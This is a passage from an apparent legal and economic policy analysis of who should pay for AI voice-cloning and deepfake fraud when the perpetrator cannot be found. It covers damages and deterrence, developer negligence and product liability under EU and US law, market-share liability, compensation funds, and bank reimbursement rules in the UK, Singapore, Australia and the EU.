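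South Korea tried a broad version of this. From 2007 it required large websites to verify the identity of anyone who posted a comment. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of two popular online services. The country's Constitutional Court struck down the rule the following year, partly because it found no clear evidence that the number of illegal posts had fallen. The case doesn't settle whether checks on voice cloning would work, because it concerned comments rather than phone fraud, but it is a good reason to ask for evidence before collecting everyone's documents.

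In New Hampshire, a narrower check on whether Kramer was entitled to display a politician's phone number would have done more, but nobody made one. Voice Broadcasting already knew who he was, so another identity check would have changed nothing. A company can check a caller's right to display a number without telling the recipient who is calling. American law already makes a similar distinction by banning false caller ID only when the caller intends to defraud, cause harm or wrongly obtain something of value, so a women's shelter can legally hide its number.

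The same approach could apply to voice cloning. A service could let anyone use its standard voices and ask for identification only from customers who want to copy a particular person's voice. The woman in hiding could then have a computer read her messages aloud without telling anyone her name. A patient cloning their own voice on the service, or a satirist imitating a president, would have to give up some privacy. That seems a much smaller loss of privacy than identifying everyone who uses a phone, though the fraudster with a downloaded model would escape this check too.

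## Suing developers and distributors when the perpetrator is missing

Damages are meant to compensate the victim and deter future wrongdoers. They can do neither if nobody finds the perpetrator, so a victim may instead sue the companies that made or supplied the tool. But most of the rules for such claims assume that the victim knows which tool caused the harm.

### Why damages rarely deter a fraudster

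Suppose a fraud does $100,000 of harm and the victim has a 2% chance of ever bringing the fraudster to court. If the court then awards exactly the victim's loss, the fraudster can expect to pay 0.02 × $100,000, or $2,000 per fraud. For the expected payment to equal the harm *h* when the chance of liability is *p*, the damages *D* have to be

*D* = *h* ÷ *p* = $100,000 ÷ 0.02 = $5,000,000.

Punitive damages are damages awarded beyond compensation for the victim's loss. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that to deter wrongdoing, courts should ordinarily award them if and only if the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

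The formula fails when the fraudster owns only $50,000. He cannot pay more than that, so his expected payment is 0.02 × $50,000, or $1,000, which is 1% of the harm. A larger award would not increase it.

| Fraudster | Damages awarded | Expected payment if 2% face a court | Expected payment if all do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay any award | $100,000 | $2,000 | $100,000 |
| Can pay any award | $5 million | $100,000 | $5 million |
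| Owns $50,000 | $100,000 or more | $1,000 | $50,000 |

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses this limit with a model of accidents in which the people who cause harm cannot pay for all of it. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) explains that such people engage in harmful activities too often and have too little reason to be careful. Fraud is worse in this respect because the fraudster profits from the harm. He might gain $100,000 and expect to pay $1,000. If he still had the stolen money when the police found him, the victim could recover it, but in the Fideuram case about €39.5 million was gone within days.

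Economists long treated a defendant who escapes and a defendant who cannot pay as the same problem. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) separates them, which matters here because better tracing solves only the first. The fraudster in the last row of the table would pay only half the harm even if every victim found him. Prison can deter someone with no money, but it also depends on finding him. Before ChatGPT, England and Wales had roughly one charge for every 1,000 frauds. At that rate, the formula would set damages at $100 million, and the fraudster with $50,000 could expect to pay $50.

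A solvent company could pay damages set at a multiple of the harm, but courts may not award them. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the US Supreme Court struck down a punitive award partly because it was so much larger than the harm. In 2003 the court added that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, so an award of 50 times the compensation would almost always be unconstitutional. French courts do not award punitive damages.

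Known companies can escape liability too. If only one victim in ten can show which website cloned the voice used against them, a website that pays ordinary damages to that one victim pays for only a tenth of the harm it helped cause.

### A negligence claim against the developer

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes someone else harm. The mother in Lyon might sue the company that ran the cloning website for negligence, or the laboratory that released the speech model.

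In England and the United States, she would first have to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that developers owe their customers a professional's duty of care and may also owe one to third parties. The mother was not a customer, and common-law courts are reluctant to make anyone protect strangers from other people's crimes. They also restrict claims for pure economic loss, which is money lost without any injury or damage to property. French law, which would probably apply to a loss in Lyon, has neither hurdle. Under the French Civil Code, anyone whose fault causes damage to another person must compensate that person, even if the damage is purely financial.

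The second element is breach, meaning that the defendant fell short of reasonable care. One well-known test, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes is contested, compares the burden *B* of a precaution with the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*. Leaving the precaution out is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a strict consent check would cost the website €300,000 a year and prevent 100 frauds of €8,000 each. The expected loss without the check is €800,000, which is more than the check costs, so a website that doesn't use it is negligent. Evidence of what competitors do would help the mother. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes industry standards already forming around adversarial testing, risk analysis and outside audits.

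The test is harder to apply to the laboratory. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that developers cannot observe downloaded copies, so a court can hardly blame the laboratory for failing to watch them. The court could blame it for an earlier decision, such as skipping tests for misuse, adding the voice-cloning feature or releasing the model. But the burden of not releasing the model includes what patients, hospitals and small firms would lose, and the benefit includes only the prevention of frauds that would not have happened with some other tool.

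If users can delete a safeguard in a minute, it prevents little harm, so it is hard to call a developer negligent for leaving it out. The less a developer can do to make an open model safe, the more the claim has to depend on the decision to release it, and courts will be slower to condemn a release than a missing consent check.

The mother must also prove causation. She needs evidence that the defendant's tool made the voice and that a consent check would have stopped the call. If the caller would have used another website instead, the lack of a check made no difference to her. Only he knows what he would have done, so this is hard to prove while he is missing.

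### The caller's crime as an intervening cause

Even if the mother proves all this, the company can argue that the caller's crime broke the chain of causation. Lawyers call such an event an intervening or superseding cause. This defence is natural in these cases because a criminal, not the company, deliberately did the harm.

Foreseeability helps the mother most here. Under the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, an intervening act does not relieve a defendant of liability if it falls within the risk that the defendant's own conduct created. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies that rule to AI and concludes that a user's malicious prompt can be a superseding cause, but that a developer who carelessly built an easily exploited tool may still share liability. If a consent check is required because fraudsters clone relatives' voices, it makes little sense to excuse a website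 because a fraudster did so.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow the defence only when a user defeats the safeguards by sophisticated means. A website with a strict check could then escape liability for a caller who found an ingenious way around it, but the Lyon caller only had to tick a box.

*Acting with AI* (2026) doubts that courts can rely so heavily on foreseeability. A developer cannot predict which false statement a language model will produce, and a user cannot predict which steps an AI agent will take. If neither can foresee how the specific harm will come about, foreseeability becomes a fiction that courts apply afterwards. This objection is stronger for autonomous agents than for voice cloning, because the cloning tool produced a convincing copy of a voice, as the company had advertised.

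*Acting with AI* also accepts that general foreseeability can establish some duty of care, but argues that it does not settle how to divide the fault. The division matters when one party is absent, because in some American states a jury can assign fault to someone who is not in court, and each defendant pays only its own share. If the jury put 90% of the fault on the unknown caller, the website would owe the mother €800 of the €8,000. In France, each party responsible for the same damage can owe the victim all of it, so the website would owe the full €8,000 and could try to recover the caller's share.

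### A claim that the tool was defective

In a product liability claim, the victim must show that the product was defective but need not show that its maker was careless. In the United States, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. A cloning website with a consent check is a plausible alternative to one without it. For a model that runs on the user's own computer, the alternative has to be a design that the user cannot easily undo. A company may also argue that software is not a product, and American product liability law usually does not cover purely financial loss.

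The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the product liability rules of 1985, treats software as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. The directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original text left out products launched on that day, and the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) added them. A model on the market before that date stays under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies it and puts it on the market again.

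A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge this by the expectations of the public at large, including people who never used the product. They also consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse, but the examples in the recitals, an inattentive machine operator and the behaviour of children, are very different from fraud.

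Several provisions would help a victim who can name the tool:

- A manufacturer's liability does not shrink because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of someone who exploits a security flaw.
- If the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, including a legal duty to build in logging.
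- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The first of these nearly eliminates the intervening-crime defence. None of them helps a victim who doesn't know who made the product, because the presumptions concern the defect and its effects. The three-year limit for bringing a claim does not start until the victim knows, or should know, who the manufacturer is, but the right to claim normally ends ten years after the product reached the market.

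The mother in Lyon could almost certainly not recover her €8,000, because the directive does not cover pure economic loss by itself. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. If the call left her with a medically recognised psychological injury, she could claim for that injury and its costs, such as therapy. Fideuram could claim nothing, because the directive compensates only natural persons.

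Someone whose colleague made a sexual deepfake of her may have a better claim. She could claim for a medically recognised psychological injury, though not for a violation of privacy alone. If the tool breaks the AI Act's new ban on systems that make such images, she could also argue that it should be presumed defective, though a court would have to accept the ban as a product safety rule.

### Open-source software and missing manufacturers

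The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Posting software on an open repository does not make it commercial. If a company builds such software into a paid product, the company is liable for the software's defects, not the original programmers. In the Lyon case, the website's owners would be liable for a flaw in the laboratory's model.

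Many open-weight models may fall outside this exception. A company can give a model away and still be supplying it in the course of business, for instance to promote its other services. The directive describes open-source software as software that anyone may freely run, study, change and share, but some model licences forbid certain uses or users. The courts will have to decide how restrictive a licence can be before the model no longer qualifies.

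Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. This rule fits a company that fine-tunes a free model and sells access to it. It works less well for the schoolteacher's deepfake, which came from a model that three pseudonymous users had trained, merged and copied. Stability AI could argue that any defect arose after the base model left its control, and the users who changed the model may not have acted commercially. Her lawyer might respond that a developer who still publishes new versions has kept control, because the definition of control includes the ability to supply updates, although nobody has to install them.

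The directive has a rule for a missing manufacturer. A victim who cannot identify a manufacturer in the EU, or an importer or other substitute there, can ask the distributor to name one. If the distributor does not name such a party or its own supplier within a month, it is liable itself. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces if an average consumer would think they were the seller. An online shop that sells a face-swapping program from an untraceable maker therefore has good reason to know its suppliers.

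This rule probably would not cover a site like CivArchive. A distributor has to supply the product in the course of a commercial activity, and a hobbyist's free model may fall outside the directive. The rule was also written for cases where the manufacturer can't be found, so a distributor can avoid liability under it by naming its supplier, even if nobody finds the person who used the product to do harm.

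### When nobody knows which tool made the fake

Courts have sometimes let victims sue without proving which defendant hurt them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not show whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not fired it, and held both liable when neither could, a rule called alternative liability.

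The same court went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell said she had developed tumours because her mother took DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Around 200 companies had made DES, and decades later she could not tell which one had made her mother's pills. The court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Under this rule, known as market-share liability, each company would pay a part of her damages equal to its share of the market unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

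| Condition | *Summers* | *Sindell* | Unknown voice generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every defendant did something wrong | Both fired carelessly | All allegedly sold a dangerous drug without proper tests or warnings | Some services may have strict consent checks |
| The real source is probably in court | Certain | Likely, if the defendants sold most of the drug | Doubtful, since the caller may have used a private copy |
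| The products carry the same risk | Not required | Yes, the drug had one formula | No, safeguards differ |
| Market shares can be estimated | Not required | Roughly, from sales | Not for copies on private computers |

A case involving an unknown voice generator does not meet most of these conditions. Sindell's claim was about a particular drug, whereas a human mimic could have made the call without any generator.

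Dividing damages by market share would also make careful companies pay too much. DES was equally dangerous whoever made it, so a company with 20% of sales had probably caused about 20% of the injuries. Suppose one voice-cloning service has a strict consent check, 80% of subscribers and 10% of the fraudulent clones, while a careless competitor has the other 20% of subscribers and 90% of the fraudulent clones. If the two services split the mother's €8,000 by market share, the careful one would pay €6,400, although its share of the fraud corresponds to €800, and being careful would save it almost nothing.

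New York's highest court rejected a similar claim against gun makers in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001). Relatives of people killed with handguns had sued the manufacturers for careless marketing, though investigators had found only one of the guns. The court held that the manufacturers owed the victims no duty of care. It also refused to apply market-share liability because guns are not identical and the companies had not all marketed them in the same way, both of which are also true of AI tools.

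France's highest civil court took a simpler approach to DES in 2009. Once a woman had proved that the drug caused her illness, each of two manufacturers had to prove that its version was not responsible. A French court could conceivably do the same with voice cloning if it knew that the voice was synthetic and came from one of two websites, neither of which checked for consent. A classifier might narrow the candidates that far. But if the voice could also realistically have come from a downloaded model, the real source might not be in court.

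In a current American case, the users are known but the tool is not. More than a dozen parents and their daughters sued a private school in Pennsylvania and several unnamed AI companies in June 2026, according to Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*. They allege that male students made hundreds of explicit deepfakes of at least 59 girls. The families may not need any special doctrine, because the boys' phones and testimony could reveal which tools they used. Plaintiffs who cannot find the perpetrator lack the best source of evidence about the tool.

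### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, for claims based on fault. It would have required less evidence from claimants, let courts demand evidence from AI providers and presumed causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. Unlike the product rules, it could have helped with purely financial losses where national law covers them.

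The European Commission listed its proposed AI Liability Directive for withdrawal in February 2025 and published the formal notice on 6 October, as EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) records. The Commission saw little prospect of agreement among governments. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* file, the Parliament's internal market committee had called the proposal premature and unnecessary.

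The withdrawal probably made little difference to the mother in Lyon. The proposal would have made it easier to prove what a known system had done. But claimants could have demanded evidence only about high-risk AI systems, a category that does not include ordinary voice cloning, and they would have had to name a specific system.

Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over whether to revive AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger. That comparison fits an AI system that malfunctions, but not a voice-cloning tool that works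 as designed when a fraudster uses it. Much of the new interest comes from incidents in which AI agents caused harm by themselves. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes a debate about who is responsible for such incidents, including those that happen during tests before release. New rules for those cases might not help people harmed by an anonymous user.

### American lawsuits and state laws

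American courts have not settled when a developer is liable for a user's crime. The closest test comes from the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. A widow and others have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman or helped him plan the attack. OpenAI argues that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI also told the court that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. If the court accepts the first argument, a voice-cloning website could say the same about a caller whose plans it never saw. The website's position is different, though, because its main service is what the fraudster needs,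 while a chatbot has many other uses.

Courts have let other cases proceed without deciding the point. In a procedural ruling in September 2026, a federal judge in California refused to pause or transfer a proposed class action by women who say that users made sexual deepfakes of them with Grok (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). In July, Google failed to end a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements its AI had made about him (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). Starbuck's claim avoids the problem of an intervening criminal because it concerns the AI's own statements.

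In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs. Florida's attorney general is seeking a state law with heavy fines and payments to victims when a chatbot is involved in a crime, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

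Minnesota has gone furthest in restricting tools that "nudify" images. Since 1 August 2026, anyone who "owns or controls" a website, app or program must not let a user access, download or use it to nudify an image, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *New law bans access to nudification technology*. The person in the picture can sue for up to three times her actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use (Minnesota House Research Department, 2026). The same summary describes an exception for tools that require technical skill from the user. Texas and California have also passed laws aimed at the operators of such tools, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*.

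Under the Minnesota law, the woman does not have to find the user, prove that the company was careless or answer the argument that a criminal intervened, as she might in a negligence claim. In the deterrence formula, triple damages make up for a one-in-three chance of liability. The attorney general's penalties can deter more, because the state can count violations in a company's logs, including those the victims never learned about. At the maximum rate, 1,000 uses would cost the company $500 million.

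The woman still has to know which service made the picture. The law may also fail to cover many open models. A developer has no control over copies on other people's computers, and the exception for skilled users may protect the developer of a general image model that people have to adapt themselves. A website that turns a photo into a nude image with one click is much easier to sue.

xAI sued to block the law as a violation of free speech, with the support of the US Justice Department. In September 2026 Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend it while the case continues, and called it a direct response to the state's conclusion that acting against users after images have spread is not enough. Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, reports that all but one of the state's legislators had voted for the law, but that some civil liberties groups thought parts of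 its wording too broad. The judge has not yet decided whether it is constitutional.

### Strict liability or negligence

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its tool causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Supporters argue that the company can spread the cost over its customers, while a victim would bear it alone. Strict liability affects both how much a company does and how carefully it does it. Under a negligence rule, a website with a good consent check pays nothing for the frauds that get through, so it has no reason to consider whether the feature is worth offering.

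That argument is much weaker for someone who gives a model away. Suppose a laboratory releases a speech model for free. The model brings the public €50 million of benefits, of which the laboratory earns €1 million, and also enables €5 million of fraud. The public is €45 million better off with the model, but under strict liability the laboratory would lose €4 million by releasing it, so it would not release it. A subscription website at least collects part of the value it creates, and can raise its prices or drop a dangerous feature.

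Under a negligence rule, the laboratory could release the model without being liable if it had taken reasonable care, which rewards precautions such as consent checks. *Acting with AI* warns that without a workable way of dividing fault, either victims get nothing or developers face liability so unpredictable that they hold back or move abroad. A clear standard of care would reduce that uncertainty for developers. It would help victims less, because they would get nothing from a careful company and would have to pay experts to prove that a company was careless, which isn't sensible when €8,000 is at stake. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan also dispute economists' usual view that negligence works better than strict liability when defendants escape or cannot pay.

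These arguments fit fairly well with a rule that would apply strict liability to paid services whose main purpose is to imitate real people, and negligence to general models. The rule would still not help any victim who cannot identify the service.

### Insurance and compensation funds

If a company might be unable to pay for harm it causes, the law can require it to buy insurance before it opens for business. In his 2005 paper, Shavell finds that compulsory insurance can improve people's decisions about whether to do something risky and how carefully to do it. But if the insurer can't see how careful a customer is, a careless customer pays the same premium as a careful one, and insurance weakens the incentive to take care. The requirement can also shut out people with little money whose activities would be worthwhile.

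An insurer can easily check whether a voice-cloning website asks speakers for consent, and charge more if it doesn't. It cannot observe what strangers do with a downloaded model, so it would have trouble setting a premium for the laboratory that released it. A fraudster would not buy insurance, and a student who shares a model for free could not afford the premium.

Motor insurance faces the same difficulty with hit-and-run drivers. EU law requires every member state to have a body that compensates people injured by unidentified vehicles, and insurers commonly fund it through a levy. A similar fund for AI fraud could pay victims without anyone having to identify the perpetrator or the tool, or find a defendant. Repaying half of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI in 2025 would have required about $450 million, plus running costs.

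The new product liability directive allows something like this. If nobody is liable, or the liable company is insolvent, a member state may compensate victims through a fund, preferably without public money. But this provision covers only damage from defective products, so a state would need a broader scheme for most fraud.

A compensation fund attracts false claims, which is one reason EU law lets states restrict payments for property damage by unidentified vehicles. Two relatives could stage a fraudulent call and a bank transfer much more easily than someone could fake a broken leg. If all AI companies paid the same levy, the careful ones would subsidise the careless ones, though the levy could vary with each company's safeguards.

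A fund only for AI fraud would also require proof that the fraudster used AI, and the mother in Lyon has no recording. If the caller was a human mimic, she would get nothing for the same €8,000 loss. Covering fraud in general would be fairer. France already has a fund for crime victims, financed by a charge on insurance contracts. It can pay fraud victims even if the police never identify the offender, but it caps the amount and pays only people on limited incomes whom the loss has left in serious difficulty.

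### Protecting developers from claims over misuse

Some proposals would shield developers instead. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests rewarding companies that join a system of private oversight with a safe harbour from tort claims, such as negligence and product liability, over users' misuse of their models. These companies would still be liable for breaking specific statutes, such as consumer protection laws, and for harm from their own use of a model. A weaker version would presume that a participating developer was not liable unless the victim proved otherwise.

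Open developers have the best case for such protection. They earn little or nothing from most users and cannot monitor them, and a large judgment could end a university project that thousands of people rely on. Without protection, the remaining open models might come mainly from companies rich enough to defend themselves or from places where a European or American judgment cannot be enforced.

The threat of a lawsuit can influence an open model only before its release, and full immunity would remove that threat. A laboratory can test how well strangers could use a speech model to imitate people, then release the model with a set of standard voices and withhold the part that copies new ones. These precautions cost money, and a developer that can never be held liable to a victim has less reason to take them. The law could protect only developers who took such precautions, but a court would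 then have to decide which precautions were reasonable, much as it does in a negligence case.

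## Making banks, phone companies and platforms bear the loss

The mother in Lyon may never learn who called her or which tool made the voice, but she knows which bank sent her money, and her phone company can look up the call. Both companies are solvent and can be sued in France. Lawmakers can require such companies to prevent fraud, or to repay victims when it succeeds, even if no one finds the fraudster.

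### Gatekeeper liability

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose a bank can prevent frauds by delaying unusual payments to new recipients, at a cost of €500 per fraud, while the police would have to spend €50,000 to catch each fraudster. If the bank would have to repay an €8,000 loss, even though it did nothing dishonest, it will spend the €500 to prevent the fraud.

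Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, applied similar reasoning to people who can stop someone else's wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate, such as an accountant who won't approve false accounts. Gatekeeper liability makes them answer for the harm if they cooperate anyway. Kraakman thought it would work under four conditions:

- The penalties available against wrongdoers do not deter serious misconduct.
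- The gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
- They can prevent it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has.
- The law can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Penalties fail to deter fraud because the police charge so few fraudsters. Some British banks also had too little reason to act, because until 2024 the code for repaying deceived customers was voluntary. In 2023 the firms that had signed it repaid 68% of the money their customers lost, and most of the others repaid 17%, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study the payments regulator commissioned.

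It is less certain that banks can reliably prevent fraud, because a fraudster can ask for cryptocurrency instead of a bank transfer. The developer of an open-weight model is even less able to prevent it, because a fraudster who has downloaded the model no longer needs the developer's cooperation.

Duties of this kind are common. Van Loo's *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability* (2020) points out that American environmental, employment and consumer law already makes large companies police the firms they work with. But *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) explains that gatekeepers may prefer not to know what a client is doing, or may be too close to the client to object. A bank that receives stolen money has the fraudster or an accomplice as a customer, and a social network may be selling advertisements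 to the fraudster. If they must pay whether or not they knew about the fraud, they gain nothing by staying ignorant.

### Britain's reimbursement rules

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks someone into making a bank transfer. British banks have long had to refund payments that a customer never authorised, but the victim of APP fraud authorises the payment herself. In *Philipp v. Barclays* (2023), a customer had been tricked into sending £700,000 to the United Arab Emirates. The UK Supreme Court held that a bank's ordinary duty of care does not require it to refuse a customer's clear instruction, even if a stranger may be deceiving her.

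Under rules that took effect on 7 October 2024, the bank that sent the money must repay the customer. It can then recover half from the receiving bank, which provided the account the fraudster used. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) sets out the main terms.

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Victims covered | Individuals, small charities and microenterprises (fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of up to €2 million) |
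| Payments covered | Transfers between UK accounts through the Faster Payments or CHAPS systems |
| Cap | £85,000 per claim |
| Excess | The sending bank may deduct up to £100 |
| Time to claim | 13 months from the last payment |
| Time to repay | Five business days, or up to 35 if the bank needs more information |
| Grounds for refusal | The customer's own fraud or gross negligence |
| Exclusions | Payments abroad, in cryptocurrency or for unlawful purposes, and disputes with genuine sellers |

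The rules apply to every method of deception, so nobody has to establish who the fraudster was or whether he used AI. The bank can refuse a claim on the ground of gross negligence only if it proves that the customer was seriously careless, for example by ignoring a specific warning about that payment. It cannot use this ground, or deduct the excess, if the customer's circumstances made her especially vulnerable to the fraud.

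The regulator originally set the cap at £415,000. It announced the reduction less than two weeks before the rules began (Better Regulation, *PSR issues policy statement confirming maximum level of reimbursement for Faster Payments*, 2024). Even so, Frontier Economics found that more than 99% of reimbursable claims were below the lower cap.

### A claim for £8,000

Suppose the mother lived in Leeds and sent £8,000 to an account at another British bank. She reports the fraud that evening, and her bank must tell the receiving bank within two hours. If her bank deducts the full excess, it repays her £7,900 and can collect

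(£8,000 − £100) ÷ 2 = £3,950

from the receiving bank.

| What happens | She gets back | Her bank bears | Receiving bank bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her bank deducts £100 | £7,900 | £3,950 | £3,950 |
| Her bank deducts nothing | £8,000 | £4,050 | £3,950 |
| Her bank proves gross negligence | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| She sent the money to an account in Spain | £0 | £0 | £0 |

The receiving bank's half is the same in the first two rows because the rules calculate it as if the sending bank had deducted the full £100. In the last two rows the bank may still choose to repay her. If she had lost £200,000, it would have to repay no more than £85,000.

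Unlike a negligence claim against the voice-cloning website, this requires little more than a bank statement and an honest account of what happened.

### Why Fideuram and Arup could not claim

Neither Fideuram nor Arup could have used these rules, because both are far too large and the money moved between accounts outside Britain. Size alone would rule out a British company as large as Arup, even if it paid the fraudsters through two London banks. If Fideuram had been eligible, the £85,000 cap would have limited its claim to roughly a thousandth of what it sent abroad.

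There are good reasons to leave large companies out. They can require a second person to approve a transfer, call the supposed sender back on a known number, and buy insurance, so they may well be able to prevent the fraud most cheaply. A small payment firm that had to repay half of a €95 million fraud could collapse. But the exclusion means that nobody compels the receiving bank to watch for stolen company money as closely as for stolen household savings. In 2025, businesses and other non-personal customers in Britain reported £76 million of APP losses.

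### Whether the British rules have reduced fraud

Victims are getting more of their money back. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that banks repaid 88% of the money in eligible claims during the first 18 months, but that figure excludes the three in ten claims they judged ineligible. Frontier Economics counted ineligible losses too and found that the share repaid rose from 54% to 65%. The share ranged from 21% to 94% across firms, partly because they keep records differently.

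The evidence conflicts on whether fraud has fallen. Frontier Economics estimates that monthly losses were 21% lower in the first year of the rules than in 2023, a saving of £73 million a year. Payment Expert (2026) reports that UK Finance, which represents the banks, recorded a 19% rise in APP losses in 2025, to £576.4 million. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports a further 22% rise in the first half of 2026.

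Much of the conflict arises because the two sources date frauds differently. Frontier Economics counts a fraud when it happens, while UK Finance counts it when the bank closes the claim. Victims of investment fraud may take 18 months to report it, so many of the claims that banks closed in 2025 concern payments made before the rules took effect. UK Finance fairly objects that the evaluation misses investment and romance scams that take a long time to come to light, since the estimate includes only frauds reported within six months. For frauds that people notice quickly, though, the comparison is still fair.

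Late reporting cannot easily explain the 25% rise in cases in the first half of 2026, because 69% of those cases were purchase scams, which victims tend to notice when the goods don't arrive. Frontier Economics' data stop in September 2025, so the rules may have reduced fraud at first without preventing a later increase.

The effect of the rules is also hard to isolate because they applied to every bank at once. The best evidence comes from differences between firms. Before the rules, some firms received 25 to 40 times as much stolen money as others, relative to their total payments. The five firms with the highest rates then cut them by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23%. Extreme rates tend to fall anyway, but probably not by this much. The firms with the highest rates also had the most to lose from paying half of each claim.

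### Singapore, Australia and the European Union

Other governments have given phone companies and platforms a larger part.

| | Position in December 2026 | When the victim is repaid | Phone companies | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | In force since October 2024 | In most eligible cases | Pay nothing | Pay nothing |
| Singapore | In force since December 2024 | If a bank or phone company broke a listed duty | Pay if they broke a duty and the bank did not | Pay nothing |
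| Australia | Passed in February 2025, with duties phased in by sector | If a regulated company broke its duties | Can share the cost | Can share the cost |
| EU | Agreed in November 2025, not yet applicable | If the fraudster posed as the victim's bank, or the bank's fraud controls were inadequate | Must cooperate with banks | Must repay banks if they ignored a warning |

Singapore's framework covers phishing, in which a criminal poses as an organisation such as a bank to obtain someone's login details. It took effect on 16 December 2024, and the final version gave banks an extra duty to monitor accounts for fraud (Reed Smith's *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams*). The regulators included phone companies because banks send official messages by text (The Asian Banker's *MAS and IMDA consult on shared framework against phishing*). Under the original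 proposal, customers would bear the loss only if the banks and phone companies had met all their duties (Malay Mail, 2023).

Singapore's proposal would not cover the Lyon call, because IMDA's *Shared Responsibility Framework for Phishing Scams* (2023) limits it to unauthorised transactions and the mother sent the money herself. A bank in Singapore that has met every listed duty also owes nothing for the frauds that still get through, so it has less reason than a British bank to look for new precautions.

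Unlike Britain, Singapore makes phone companies pay for their failures. Frauds that began with a call or text made up 16% of British APP cases in the first half of 2026 but 33% of the losses. They averaged about £4,700 per case, compared with £1,300 for frauds that began online. UK Finance (2026) wants enforceable duties for phone companies and platforms. Its members would benefit from sharing the cost, but the figures support its argument. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) goes less far. It schedules a consultation for December 2026 on collecting yearly data about the platforms that fraudsters use, and decisions for May 2027.

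Australia's Scams Prevention Framework covers the most industries. The government can designate sectors, starting with banks, phone companies and digital platforms. Companies in a designated sector must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. A victim can complain to an ombudsman, who can divide the compensation between several companies. But the victim has to show that at least one of them broke its duties, which is difficult when the companies hold the evidence. *Australia lags behind on scam victim reimbursement*, an opinion article in Independent Australia, says many victims still bear their own losses.

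The EU's new Payment Services Regulation would require banks to refund customers tricked by a fraudster posing as their bank. The Lyon caller posed as a son, so the mother would have to argue that her bank's fraud controls were inadequate. A bank that has refunded a customer could recover the money from a platform that knew about the fraudulent content and left it up. Very large platforms would also have to check that companies advertising financial services are authorised to offer them. The two platform rules would help against deepfake investment advertisements, but not against a private phone call.

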